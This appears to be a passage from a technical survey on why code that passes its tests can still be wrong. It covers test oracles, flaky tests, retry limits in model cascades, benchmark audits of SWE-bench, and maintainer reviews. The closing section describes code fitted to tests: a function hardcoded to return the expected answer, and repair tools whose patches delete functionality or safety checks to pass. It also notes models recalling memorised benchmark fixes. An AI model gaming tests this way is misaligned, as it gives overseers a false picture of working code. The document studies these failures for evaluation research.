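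The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that there are exceptions. If a function has few possible inputs, someone can test them all. There are only 1,110 non-empty lists of up to three digits, so someone could easily run the digits function on all of them, but they would also have to supply the correct output for each one.

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that tells correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, note that researchers have made far more progress on generating test inputs than on checking the outputs. A computer can produce a million lists of digits in moments, but working out the right answer for each takes a person or a program that already does the job.

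Barr and colleagues define two properties of an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A false acceptance therefore breaks soundness, and a false rejection breaks completeness. In general, no oracle has both properties.

Detecting a crash doesn't require an expected output, so Barr and colleagues class it as an implicit oracle, which relies on general knowledge of what counts as a fault. But a crash can be the right behaviour, such as when a function stops with an exception that the specification requires for an empty list.

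Two programs that pass the same tests can also give different answers on other inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes two solutions to a contest problem about removing neighbouring pairs of numbers to get the highest score. Both passed every official test but disagreed on a new input. Each input has only one highest score, so at least one program must be wrong.

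Even when a program is checked against its specification on every input, the specification itself may be wrong. The essay on Dijkstra's remark includes a formal specification for a short function that finds the item before a given item in a list. While checking the essay, its author noticed that the specification wrongly ruled out a correct result for one arrangement of the list.

### Why a failure is not conclusive

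The same essay claims that tests can miss bugs but cannot raise false alarms. That is true only if the expected output is right, the test demands nothing beyond the task, and the environment works properly. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* takes a more cautious view and treats oracles as useful but fallible guides, which can produce both a "miss" and a "false alarm". (Papers on code generation usually call a miss a "false positive", because the test result was positive. The essay calls it a "false negative", because the test reported no bug.)

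Wrong expected outputs, which are common in self-generated tests, cause some false alarms. Tests can also be too strict, even when people wrote them for real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for behaviour missing from the task description. When a few other faults are counted, 59.4 per cent of the tasks were flawed.

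One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that didn't define a function with that name failed with an import error. Another task came from a code change that had fixed three bugs in one function. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

The developers had written those tests to check their own change, so the tests could rely on details that another correct solution wouldn't share. A cascade that uses a project's tests could reject correct code for the same reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too weak. Some of the code that failed in the repository experiments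 described earlier was therefore probably correct.

The environment can also make a correct program fail. A program that uses NumPy, a library for numerical work, crashes if the sandbox doesn't have it. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Even a fast program can exceed its time limit on a busy machine.

Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. The cause may be timing, random numbers or a slow network. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes a test that failed whenever it happened to pick a forbidden value for a setting, because the model that wrote it didn't know which values were permitted. In another study that the paper describes, 76 per cent of the model-written tests that compiled passed all five runs. The rest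 included tests that failed every time, so the flaky share is unknown.

Flaky tests are hard to recognise by reading them. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) evaluated three language-model detectors on projects they had not seen. The detectors did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The researchers also examined 86 flaky tests by hand, and for 58 per cent they couldn't find a cause in the test's code or log.

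Running a failed test again is a simpler remedy. Suppose a suite has 20 tests, and each fails at random 5 per cent of the time on correct code. The suite would reject correct code 64 per cent of the time. If the system reruns each failed test once and accepts a pass on the second run, that rate falls to about 5 per cent. However, rerunning also makes the system more likely to accept wrong code that fails only some of the time.

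When a check fails, people tend to blame the code first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, found 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject good work and 2 caused them to accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

False acceptances may not be rare despite that lopsided count, because they look like successes, while a false rejection leaves a surprising failure for someone to investigate. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), people who reviewed model-written tests judged 53.6 per cent of them correct but incomplete, a weakness that can let wrong code through.

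### How far to trust accepted code

The chance that accepted code is correct depends on the model that wrote it as well as on the tests. Suppose a small model attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 700 right, and the tests pass all correct code and 20 per cent of wrong code. The system accepts the 700 correct programs and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so about 92 per cent of accepted programs are correct. It escalates the other 240 tasks, but even a large model that never makes a mistake can't fix the 60 wrong programs, because they are never sent to it. If a weaker small model gets only 400 right and the tests still pass 20 per cent of wrong code, the system accepts 120 wrong programs, and only about 77 per cent of accepted programs are correct.

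| Out of 1,000 tasks | Small model right on 700 | Small model right on 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 700 | 400 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 60 | 120 |
| All programs accepted | 760 | 520 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Tasks escalated | 240 | 480 |
| Final accuracy with a perfect large model | 94% | 88% |

The tests catch four out of five wrong programs in both columns, but a passing program from the weaker model is about three times as likely to be wrong. The weaker model writes more wrong programs and fewer correct ones, so wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass.

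This calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the small model gets right. As before, $m$ is the share of its errors that the check misses, and $f$ is the share of its correct programs that the check rejects. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)m}$$

The cascade's accuracy cannot exceed $1 - (1-p)m$, even with a perfect large model. Berlanga's HumanEval+ results are close to the first column of the table. The small model was right on 79 per cent of the tasks and the tests missed 29 per cent of its errors, so no large model could have raised the cascade's score above 94 per cent.

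The rule is easier to apply to a single task in terms of odds. With $f = 0$ and $m = 0.2$, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by $1/0.2 = 5$. If the small model's code has a 70 per cent chance of being correct before it is tested, a pass raises that chance to 92 per cent. If the task is so hard that the chance is only 5 per cent, a pass raises it to 21 per cent, so the code is still probably wrong.

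False rejections mainly raise the cost. Suppose the tests in the first column also reject 10 per cent of correct programs. Another 70 tasks then go to the large model, and the average cost per task rises from 3.5 to 4.2 at the prices in the earlier worked example. The final accuracy stays at 94 per cent if the large model is always correct.

The damage is greater if nothing follows a rejection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent whose patches were approved or rejected by a language model. With one attempt per issue and no fallback, the agent solved 32.5 per cent of issues if the system submitted every patch, and 25.1 per cent if it submitted only approved ones.

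Bayes' rule applies to failures too. In the example with 10 per cent false rejections, the tests reject 70 correct programs and 240 wrong ones, so 23 per cent of the rejected programs are correct. If the small model improves and gets 950 tasks right, the same tests reject 95 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, so 70 per cent of the rejected programs are correct. The better the small model, the more likely a rejected program is to be correct. Similarly, OpenAI's audit found that more than half of the tasks a strong model kept failing were flawed.

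### Retrying until something passes

Several systems described earlier let the small model try again before they escalate. Suppose that on a particular task each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and wrong but passing with probability $w$, and that correct code always passes. The first passing program arrives on attempt $k$ and is correct with probability $(1-p-w)^{k-1}p$, because every earlier attempt must have failed. Adding this up over $N$ attempts gives

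$$P(\text{correct code accepted}) = \frac{p}{p+w}\left(1-(1-p-w)^N\right)$$

The part in large brackets is the chance that something passes, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front doesn't depend on $N$, so the probability that the system accepts a correct program approaches $p/(p+w)$, and more attempts can't raise it any higher. Iyengar proves a more general version that allows for false rejections and for several models working on the same task.

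On a hard task, the small model's code might be correct 2 per cent of the time and wrong but still pass the tests 5 per cent of the time. The large model might solve the same task 60 per cent of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Escalated | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 93.0% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 14.7% | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| 50 | 27.8% | 69.5% | 2.7% | 29.4% |
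| No limit | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% |

With one attempt, the system nearly always detects that the small model has failed and calls the large one, but with 50 attempts it almost never does, because some wrong program has passed the tests by then. Final accuracy falls by half, although the system's records would show the small model succeeding 97 per cent of the time.

Retrying raises accuracy on a task only if $p/(p+w)$ is higher than the large model's chance of solving it. On an easy task where $p$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 0.04, the fraction is 95 per cent, so retrying is probably as good as calling the large model, and much cheaper. On the hard task the fraction is 29 per cent, and every retry lowers the expected accuracy.

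The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If a model keeps writing the same program, retrying helps less, but there are also fewer different errors that the tests could miss. Fresh attempts are closer to independent than repairs, which in Verma's experiments often repeated the failed program almost word for word.

### The resampling study

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on real models. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its code passed the tests. Like Berlanga, they used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept code and the extended tests to score it. They had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task for most models, and at least 50 per MBPP task.

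For each model, one study estimated how often code that passed the tests was correct. This is the accuracy the model would reach if it could retry until its code passed. Weaker models had lower accuracy by this measure. In many cases it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, so no number of retries would have been enough to match GPT-4o.

A few weak test suites caused much of the problem. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90 per cent of passing code was correct, and the difference between strong and weak models was larger on these tasks. Iyengar found a similar pattern in CodeContests, where the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but accepted many for a few. An average miss rate can therefore hide tasks on which passing the tests is very weak evidence that the code is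 correct.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the wrong programs that had passed. One was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't reveal the mistake. Other programs mishandled an empty list or were too slow for larger inputs.

The extended tests were imperfect too. On 28 MBPP tasks, a fault in the scoring code caused every solution from every model to be rejected, so Stroebl and colleagues dropped those tasks. Some of the errors they counted may be matters of interpretation, because the task descriptions often don't specify what should happen in unusual cases.

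### Why the best number of attempts is small

The risk of false acceptance grows with the number of attempts because the easy tasks pass first and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. In it, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the rest are hard, and a generated program is correct 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 13 per cent on hard ones. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. By Bayes' rule, a program that passes is correct 96 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 37 per cent on hard ones.

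These figures give the following results for 1,000 tasks:

| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Tasks still without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| Second | 85 | 61 | 184 |
| Third | 28 | 39 | 117 |

Hard tasks make up 42 per cent of all tasks at the start, 83 per cent of those left after one attempt, and 97 per cent of those left after two. From the third attempt on, the system accepts more wrong programs than correct ones.

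The number of attempts worth making depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile (85 correct programs against 61 wrong ones) and the third is not (28 against 39). If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one attempt. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good, because it produces 110 wrong programs along with 559 correct ones.

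The experiments with real programs gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and treated computing as free. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. It varied more when they assumed less harm. As attempts continued, the share of passing code that was wrong rose steeply with Llama 3.1 70B but slowly with the Code Llama models, and they found no clear reason for the difference.

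They counted a task without a passing program as worth nothing. In a cascade, such a task goes to the large model, so giving up early has more benefit. The second attempt in the table settles 146 tasks and gets 58 per cent of them right. If the large model would have solved more than 58 per cent of those tasks, the second attempt lowers the cascade's accuracy. The third attempt gets 42 per cent right, which the large model could beat even more easily. Retrying may still make sense because it saves money, but the savings come partly from tasks that the large model would have got right.

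### Are weak models' errors harder to catch?

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, perhaps because they understand the tasks less well. But their "false positive rate" is the share of passing code that is wrong. As the example with 1,000 tasks showed, that share rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if each mistake is just as likely to be caught. To tell whether weak models' errors are harder to catch, we need $m$, the share of wrong code that passes.

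Iyengar used the programs Stroebl and colleagues had released to calculate, for each task, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it was generally higher for stronger models. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97, and the correlation across ten models on MBPP was 0.95. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the result from Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models.

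A strong model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests than a weak model's, even though its passing code is more likely to be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 85 per cent. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 100 correct ones and 900 wrong ones, of which about 14 pass at Iyengar's rate of 1.5 per cent. Around 12 per cent of its passing code is wrong. The strong model writes 850 correct programs and 150 wrong ones, of which about 47 pass at a rate of 31 per cent. About 5 per cent of its passing code is wrong, although each of its wrong programs is about 20 times as likely to pass.

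If 10 per cent of each model's wrong programs passed the tests, 47 per cent of the weak model's passing code would be wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the strong model's. The difference in how often the models are right before any test could therefore explain the whole gap that Stroebl and colleagues found, and would by itself produce a larger one. The gap is narrower because the weak model's errors are more obvious. It is unclear exactly how much each factor contributes, because both papers average over tasks and the rates vary widely between tasks. But the data don't support the idea that weak models' wrong code is especially likely to pass the tests.

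Strong models' wrong programs may pass tests more often because their errors tend to be small slips in otherwise correct code, whereas a weak model's program often fails on the first input. Strong models also solve most of the tasks that have thorough tests, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be on tasks with less thorough tests.

Iyengar's reanalysis reuses the old HumanEval and MBPP programs. The new test runs on CodeContests covered 80,403 programs and showed the same ordering, but they involved only two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B. None of the models in these comparisons is newer than 2024. The formulas hold for any model, but the rates have to be measured again, and Iyengar recommends doing so whenever the model that writes the code changes. In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose an operator replaces a small model that is right on 700 with one that is right on 850. Errors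 fall from 300 to 150. The tests missed 20 per cent of the old model's errors, so false acceptances fall only if the tests miss less than 40 per cent of the new model's.

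## How often is code that passes its tests wrong?

To measure how much wrong code a set of tests accepts, researchers need a stricter check than those tests. They usually run the accepted code on more tests or ask experienced programmers to read it.

### Short functions

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus and used it to build HumanEval+, which averages 764 tests per problem. The original HumanEval averages fewer than ten. For each problem, the researchers showed ChatGPT a correct solution and some existing inputs and asked for harder inputs. A program then made small changes to about 30 of these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to 1,000 more. The correct solution supplied the expected outputs. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also wrote conditions that every valid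 input must meet, so that no program would fail on an input the task didn't allow.

One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements but then converted them to a Python set, which removes duplicates and doesn't keep the order. In the original tests, the answers were short runs such as 2, 3, 4, which happened to come out of the set in ascending order. An extended test used the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs. The function should have returned 1, 6, 8, but it returned 8, 1, 6.

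Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly all scored lower on the extended tests. The counts below come from their percentages for one program per problem.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 54 | 44 | 19% | 8% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 85 | 70 | 18% | 16% |
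| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% |

As in Iyengar's analysis, the tests missed a larger share of the stronger models' errors, even though those models' passing code was generally more reliable.

These models are old, but the original tests still miss errors in code written by newer models. In Berlanga's 2026 experiments, 7 per cent of the small model's programs that passed the original HumanEval tests failed the extended ones. For MBPP, the share was 12 per cent.

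Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also selected small subsets of them, and the number of GPT-4's 20 hidden errors that each subset caught depended heavily on how the tests were chosen. About 11 tests per problem, chosen to run every branch of the correct solution, caught 4. A similar number, chosen to catch small bugs planted in the correct solution, caught 9. About 14 tests, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, caught 16. Running every part of a program is therefore weak evidence that it works, since a wrong line can still give the right output for the input being tested.

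Liu and colleagues also found errors in 18 of the benchmark's own 164 solutions. One solution, for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the mistake.

### Passing changes to real projects

Each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, comes with the fix the project's developers made. The benchmark scores a model's change by running only the test files the developers edited in that fix, so the change can pass even if it breaks something the project's other test files would have caught.

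Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran those other files on 877 passing changes from three coding agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. After they excluded flaky tests and tests of coding style, 68 of the changes (7.8 per cent) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

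To find errors that no existing test could catch, they developed PatchDiff, which searches for a test that separates a model's change from the developers' fix:

1. Run the project's tests on both versions and record the chain of function calls that leads to the changed code.
2. Pick up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
3. Show a language model (GPT-4o mini) both versions and the surrounding code, and ask for a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. Collect ten answers for each function.
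4. Let the model repair faulty tests, up to twice.
5. Run each remaining test 20 times on both versions. Keep it if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 changes, or 29.6 per cent. Of these, 215 had passed all of the developers' tests.

A difference is not always an error, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One wrong change was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which in one mode rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The model turned the check off in that mode, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. One undecided change fixed an error that occurred when a program saved a chart. In the model's version, a reloaded chart lost its link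 to the canvas it was drawn on, while the developers' version kept the link. The issue didn't specify whether the link should be kept.

If the sample is typical, about 11 per cent of all passing changes were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). This estimate counts the undecided changes as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31 per cent. Later papers sometimes treat every change that behaved differently as wrong. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites 29.6 per cent, the share that behaved differently, as the share of passing changes that are incorrect.

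### How the rate changes with better tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where a model's change and the developers' fix gave different results on a new test. They found 36 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in two columns, x and y, but the original test had gaps at the same points in both columns. An agent's change removed the gaps from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a gap.

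*UTBoost* also found a bug in the scoring program, which reads the test log to see which tests passed. Some log entries ran over two lines, and the program read part of a comment as a test name. Fixing the bug changed the list of required tests for more than half the tasks and exposed 64 wrong changes in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified. The fix and the new tests together exposed 345 wrong changes that the benchmarks had recorded as passing. A cascade also needs software to interpret its test results, and a bug in that software can let wrong code through even if the tests are good.

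*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a stronger successor to that paper with the same lead author, Boxi Yu, used GPT-5 to write tests for the parts of the code related to each fix. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the fix that passed those tests, and further tests to catch them. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run increased the average drop in agents' scores only from 10.3 to 11.3 points, while the tests aimed at wrong versions raised it to 14.6.

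The final tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8 per cent, of 11,041 passing changes from 30 leading agents, submitted by the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place. The *UTBoost* tests had rejected only 105 of the same changes, or about 1 per cent.

Some of the 2,184 rejected changes may be acceptable. The researchers checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before the final count. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejections to 1,683, or 15.2 per cent. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected changes by type of error, but they had no category for changes whose correctness is unclear, which was by far the largest group in the work by Wang and colleagues.

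An example in *SWE-ABS* shows how unclear a requirement can be. The issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, and the changes from 25 agents don't. Those changes work for text passwords but fail if someone has entered the password as a number. *SWE-ABS* counts them as wrong, though a user who always writes passwords as text would never notice.

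Li and colleagues tested the benchmark by slightly altering the developers' fixes so that the code behaved differently, then running the existing tests. For 77 per cent of the 500 tasks, at least one altered version passed. This shows how many tasks have tests that a wrong change could pass, but it doesn't measure how often agents write one. When the researchers added 1,014 new tests, covering 211 tasks, the scores of the top ten agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 per cent.

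### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its audit, described earlier, had found tests that reject correct fixes. The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each task to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 was given a short piece of one task's description and explained the fix in detail, including the exact condition the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a third fix from little more than the task's identifier.

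Such memories can help a model pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of Django. A model working on a company's private code would have no such memory, so equally strict tests would probably reject more of its correct work. A cascade would then escalate more tasks than its benchmark results suggest.

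OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In that audit, engineers named weak tests, which can let incomplete fixes through, as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the tasks. An automated review put the share at 4.1 per cent. The problem may be larger than either figure suggests. *SWE-ABS* added tests to 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The study included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, but its result suggests that harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

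### Would the project's maintainers accept it?

Maintainers look after a software project and decide whether to merge proposed changes into its main version. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes as they would review any other. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told which changes people had written.

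The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had accepted every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent would become a score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

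The maintainers chose a main reason for each refusal. Some changes didn't properly fix the issue, and some broke other code. Many had poor code quality, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more refusals for failing to fix the issue than the version before it. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than the Claude models'.

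Minor complaints don't explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainers rated it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, models' scores were only about half their test scores. About 85 per cent of the human fixes met that standard.

The comparison is harsh on the models because they had one attempt with no comments, while human developers normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. But METR also made it more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though a real project would usually require them. The comparison covers only three of the benchmark's twelve projects and no models from 2026.

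In METR's study, maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one valid fix among them. OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### What kinds of errors tests miss

| Error | Example | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled input | A curve-fitting function fails if only one column has missing data | The test had gaps in both columns |
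| Misread requirement | A function adds up a whole list instead of its first and last numbers | The same model wrote the tests and misread the task in the same way |
| Damage elsewhere | A change alters how Django stores special characters but not the function that turns the stored text into links | No test ran the second function on the new format |
| Slow code | A correct function takes minutes on a long list | The lists in the tests were short |
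| Insecure code | A login function copies whatever the user types into a database command | The tests used ordinary names |
| Code that is hard to maintain | A change copies a block of code instead of reusing a function | The tests checked only behaviour |

In the Django example from Li and colleagues, an agent changed only the function named in the issue, while the developers also updated the function that depended on it.

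Studies disagree about which errors are most common, partly because they examine different code. PatchDiff tests functions that call the changed code. Of the 22 wrong changes that Wang and colleagues identified, 11 fixed the issue but damaged something else, six fixed only part of the issue, three included unnecessary changes that caused harm, and two contained plain mistakes. *SWE-ABS* concentrated on code in the same function or class as the fix and had no category for damage elsewhere. Among its 100 rejected changes, 47 had faulty logic and 35 missed some cases.

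Damage to existing features is the easiest of these errors for a cascade to reduce, because a project usually has tests for those features. Running all of those tests would have caught 11 of the 22 wrong changes.

A time limit catches slow code only if at least one test input is large. Slow programs are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues found 18 faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, and three of them were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

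Insecure code can pass any number of ordinary tests because it does what ordinary users want. The login function in the table works for every normal name, but an attacker can type part of a database command instead of a name and may get in without a password. A tester has to attack the program to detect this weakness, and record the result separately from the ordinary tests. The studies in this section didn't do that, so their error rates leave out code that works but is unsafe.

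Accepting hard-to-maintain code is not a false acceptance if the code does what the specification requires. For example, a change that copies a block of code may work correctly now but cause trouble later, when someone updates one copy and forgets the other. METR's figure of roughly half includes both changes like this and changes that don't work, so it is not an estimate of how often passing code behaves wrongly.

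### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, examined 33 studies of code changes and the tests used to judge them, and chose not to calculate an overall error rate. The studies use different programs, tests and definitions of "wrong". The choice of tests can change the result considerably. Of the two sets of extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, one rejected 1 per cent of the changes and the other rejected 20 per cent of the same changes.

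The system that writes the code matters just as much. One study in the audit covers PraPR, an older repair tool that tries many small edits to a program. Of the 1,988 edits that passed the tests, 1,905 (96 per cent) were wrong. When a tool tries a large number of mostly wrong edits, many wrong ones will pass the tests, as the earlier calculation about retrying suggests.

Even people who apply the same definition can disagree. In another study, 35 professional developers judged 189 changes. Five developers judged each change, and all five agreed on only 62 per cent of the changes.

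Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment that is closer to a self-testing cascade than the others. It used 449 real issues, with tests written by a language model. Of the changes that passed those tests, 21.8 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0 per cent of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Suppose a cascade handles 1,000 tasks and the small model's code passes its tests on 600 of them. The last column shows how many of those 600 answers would be wrong by each study's standard.

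| Tests that accepted the code | What counted as wrong | Share of passing code | Wrong answers among 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests, GPT-4 | Failed HumanEval+ | 13.8% | 83 |
| Original MBPP tests, Berlanga's small model | Failed MBPP+ | 11.9% | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified, three agents | Failed the project's other tests | 7.8% | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified, three agents | Judged wrong by researchers (estimate) | 11.0% | 66 |
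| SWE-bench Verified, 30 agents | Failed the *UTBoost* tests | 1.0% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 30 agents | Failed the *SWE-ABS* tests | 19.8% | 119 |
| Model-written tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed hidden tests | 21.8% | 131 |
| Model-written tests, GPT-4o | Failed hidden tests | 33.0% | 198 |
| SWE-bench Verified, five models | Maintainers would refuse it (adjusted) | About 50% | About 300 |

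At the *SWE-ABS* rate, for example, the cascade could get at most 88 per cent of the 1,000 tasks right, however good the large model was.

A real cascade could easily do worse than the SWE-bench rows suggest. Most of the agents in those studies used some of the strongest models of their time, and code that passes its tests is usually less reliable when a small model wrote it. A cascade working on a new issue would also lack tests like the ones developers wrote for each SWE-bench fix.

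An operator can estimate the rate for a particular cascade by having someone carefully check a random sample of the code it accepted. A small sample gives only a rough answer. If 10 of 100 accepted programs are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 per cent.

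## What happens when code is fitted to the tests and not to the task?

Most of the wrong programs described so far were honest mistakes, meaning real attempts at the task that failed on inputs nobody had tested. Code can also pass because its author shaped it to match the tests. In the task of finding the largest number that a list of digits can form, the visible test expects 321 for the digits 1, 2 and 3. This function passes:

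```python
def largest(digits):
    if digits == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 321
```

It returns nothing for any other list. The earlier function that reversed the list passes the same test, but it is at least an attempt at the task. If the system adds a visible test with the digits 2, 3 and 1, the reversing function fails, while the author of the function above can pass it by adding two lines. More visible tests therefore expose more mistakes in real attempts, but fitted code can store the extra answers, although one test that its author hasn't seen would expose it.

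Researchers call this overfitting, a machine learning term for when a system does well on the examples used to build it and badly on new ones. It can happen without intent to deceive, and some of the clearest cases come from tools that contained no language model.

### Repair tools that accepted any passing patch

GenProg, an early program repair tool, started with a program that failed at least one of its tests. It deleted lines or copied them from elsewhere in the program until every test passed. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, then built a fourth tool, Kali, which could only remove functionality.

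| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing patches that only removed functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | Not applicable | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Many of the reported fixes didn't pass the tests. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it exited without an error code. Of the bugs with a passing patch, only 11 to 20 per cent had a correct one.

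A patch can pass the tests by deleting a feature they don't check. Suppose a program crashes while reading the comments stored in an image file. Deleting the code that reads comments stops the crash, and if no test checks the comments, every test passes. Some of the real patches removed safety checks and opened security holes.

Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg on the bugs it had fixed wrongly, adding tests that the wrong patches failed. This time GenProg found no patches. In a cascade, those bugs would have gone to the large model.

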